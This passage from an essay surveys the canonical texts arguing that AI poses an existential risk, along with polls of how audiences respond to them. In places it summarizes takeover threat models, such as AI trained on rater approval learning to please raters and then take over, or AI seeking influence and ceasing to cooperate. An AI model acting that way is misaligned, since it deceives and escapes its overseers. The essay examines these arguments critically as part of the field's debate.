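Two years after her critique, Grace and Nathan Young published AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*. The first argument, "competent non-aligned agents", is the one all four texts develop. The second is Ngo's "second species" argument. In the third, people lose control because AI makes better decisions than they do, and in the fourth, because events move too fast for them. The other six are that AI could give some people the power to impose values that others would find catastrophic, that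 it could help people build terrible weapons, that nobody understands how it works, that it will intensify destructive competition, that anything with very large effects carries large risks, and that experts are worried.

AI Impacts warned that the ten arguments aren't independent, and that some describe the same route to the same catastrophe in different terms. It also named people who had discussed each argument favourably, listing Bostrom and Yudkowsky under competent agents. Surprisingly for a group that knows this literature well, it put Carlsmith's 2021 writing under loss of control through speed, although his six premises are much closer to the competent agents argument.

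Some readers did not think the list was complete. On the forum version of AI Impacts' list, one commenter was concerned about AI but thought none of the ten arguments explained why. When asked for a reason, the commenter gave several, including AI persuasive enough to take over institutions. Another thought the counterarguments were so weak that the authors could not have been talking to good critics.

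The authors then tried the arguments on about 570 members of the American public in four polls, described in AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* Each person estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one argument, rated how compelling it was, and gave the estimate again. In the main poll, of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% didn't change it. The average estimate was 24% and the median was 11%, and the arguments raised estimates by only about 1.3% on average.

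An earlier and much smaller round had the opposite result, with 21 people lowering their estimates and seven raising them. The authors think the cause was the counterarguments they had printed under each argument in that round.

They also included a fake argument as a control. They presented it as a reason to think AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute a lot to music production. People rated it the third most compelling of the eleven, though it was among the worst at raising their estimates. The poll is therefore weak evidence of which argument the public finds best. The arguments that raised estimates most were about human misuse of power, dangerous tools and speed. Those about competent agents and the second species ranked lower, and the one from expert opinion ranked last.

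### One sentence and one book

The statement about AI risk that reaches the public most easily contains no argument. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a single sentence, which begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and hundreds of AI researchers and industry leaders signed it. 80,000 Hours opens its case by mentioning the statement. Pollsters used its exact wording with American voters in 2023 and Harvard undergraduates in 2024, and 70% of the voters and about 40% of the undergraduates agreed. People who disagree about nearly every premise can sign it, so its success shows that the conclusion has spread but tells us very little about which version of the argument spread with it.

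The 2025 book has a much stronger claim to a general audience than the other three texts. Soares has discussed it at universities, including in a talk and question session at the University of Texas at Austin that Aaronson (2026), a computer scientist there, announced on his blog. Kraus's review for Lawfare brought it to readers who work on law and policy. Such attention does not mean that lawmakers have adopted the book's account of the problem.

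Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, provide the one measurement of how the book's argument affects an audience. They surveyed people at a Harvard talk in March 2026, where Soares spoke for 13 minutes and then discussed objections with Kestin. About 180 people came, and 89 answered the same questions before and after. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment if AI companies carry on largely unimpeded rose from 50% to 70%. Agreement with the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement rose from 93% to 96%.

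These numbers are very high, but the respondents had chosen to attend a talk about a book with that title, and one of the book's authors helped to run the survey. Of the 89 respondents, 73 said they had already heard at least a moderate amount about the subject. The changes in their estimates are more informative than the estimates themselves. Of the 15 people who knew only a little, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten who called themselves experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them.

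The question assumes that nobody interferes with the companies, so it is close to the book's conditional claim. After an hour with Soares, a friendly audience gave an average estimate of only 57%, so many of them had accepted that the danger is serious without accepting the book's level of confidence.

### What the choice of four leaves out

None of the four texts shows all four habits across all these groups. Carlsmith's report comes closest among people who write introductions for newcomers, and the 2022 list has a similar position among some LessWrong readers. The book is the most likely to reach people outside the field. Ngo's report was important in teaching around 2021, but there is less sign of its use since then. None of the four has fully replaced Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

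Other texts could reasonably have been on the list. In "What failure looks like" (2019), Christiano argued that AI may slowly steer society towards whatever is easy to measure, or learn to seek influence and stop cooperating once people depend on it. Ajeya Cotra argued in a 2022 report that if companies train AI by rewarding what human raters approve of, and take no specific countermeasures, the AI will probably learn to please the raters and eventually take over. In "Gradual Disempowerment" (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued that economies, governments and cultures could stop serving people even if no AI schemes against them.

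"Gradual Disempowerment" is the awkward omission, because it is on 80,000 Hours' list of essential readings and both BlueDot and the MIT group teach its subject. After taking BlueDot's course, the economist Jason Collins compiled a syllabus on that subject, *A gradual disempowerment reading list* (2026). Judged by teaching alone, the paper has a better claim to be canonical in 2026 than Ngo's report or Yudkowsky's list.

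Leaving such texts out makes the field look more united than it is. If somebody picks four texts because each argues that AI with the wrong goals could take over, the four will agree that this is the danger. In a survey Nanda mentions, researchers on average rated five routes to catastrophe about equally plausible, though individual opinions were often polarised. Four texts about one of those routes can't represent those researchers' views.

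The physicist Michael Nielsen thinks this emphasis has done harm. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), he argues that the basic danger is the power superintelligence would give people, including easier access to dangerous technologies, whether or not an AI ever goes rogue. In his view, many people find the rogue AI story implausible and wrongly conclude that there is no existential risk. If he is right, a canon of these four texts would encourage that mistake.

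Putting the texts in date order can also mislead, by suggesting a single argument that grew steadily more confident. Yudkowsky dates the contents of his 2022 list to years before he published it, and the field didn't converge on his confidence. Rohin Shah, who now leads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, told Robert Wiblin in an interview that there is "no particularly compelling argument" that AI will end up with catastrophically wrong goals by default. He thinks the arguments make it plausible, and that this is reason enough to work on preventing it. Wiblin presented this as a minority view among people who work on AI safety, but Shah runs one of the largest safety teams.

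### Convenient targets

Without an agreed text, people on both sides can choose whichever one suits them. A critic who wants an easy win can choose the 2025 book, because a single plausible way to survive is enough to refute its claim of near certainty. That would leave Carlsmith's much lower estimate untouched, and many people would consider even that estimate high enough to justify drastic measures. Critics may also choose a short text for honest reasons. *Ten counter-arguments that AI is (not) an existential risk (for now)* replies only to AI Impacts' brief summaries, "mainly to keep things tractable". Readers who miss that remark could easily think the paper answers the full arguments.

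Defenders, too, can switch between texts when challenged. Someone who has told an audience that everyone will die can answer a hard question with Carlsmith's careful premises, which support a much weaker conclusion. They can also return to an older text when a newer one is hard to defend.

Both moves appear in the discussion of the 2026 reappraisal, where each participant could point to a real passage. The reappraisal's author rejected Yudkowsky's claim that the world can't just decide not to build AGI, and cited Yudkowsky and Soares's book as evidence that it could. A commenter replied by quoting the list's exception for a complete worldwide halt. Another commenter remembered MIRI's writing as predicting an AI that would improve itself within days or months, before anything comparable existed, and said that people now deny it was ever a prediction. Someone answered that the text to consult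 was Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter, in which he was openly undecided about speed.

It would help if critics said which text they were answering and which others their objection also affects. An objection to pivotal acts, for instance, counts against the 2022 list and almost nothing else. Showing that training reliably gives an AI the goal it rewards would be far more damaging, because it would refute the central argument of both the list and the book, and much of the reports by Ngo and Carlsmith. Before hearing an objection, defenders could name the text they are prepared to defend.
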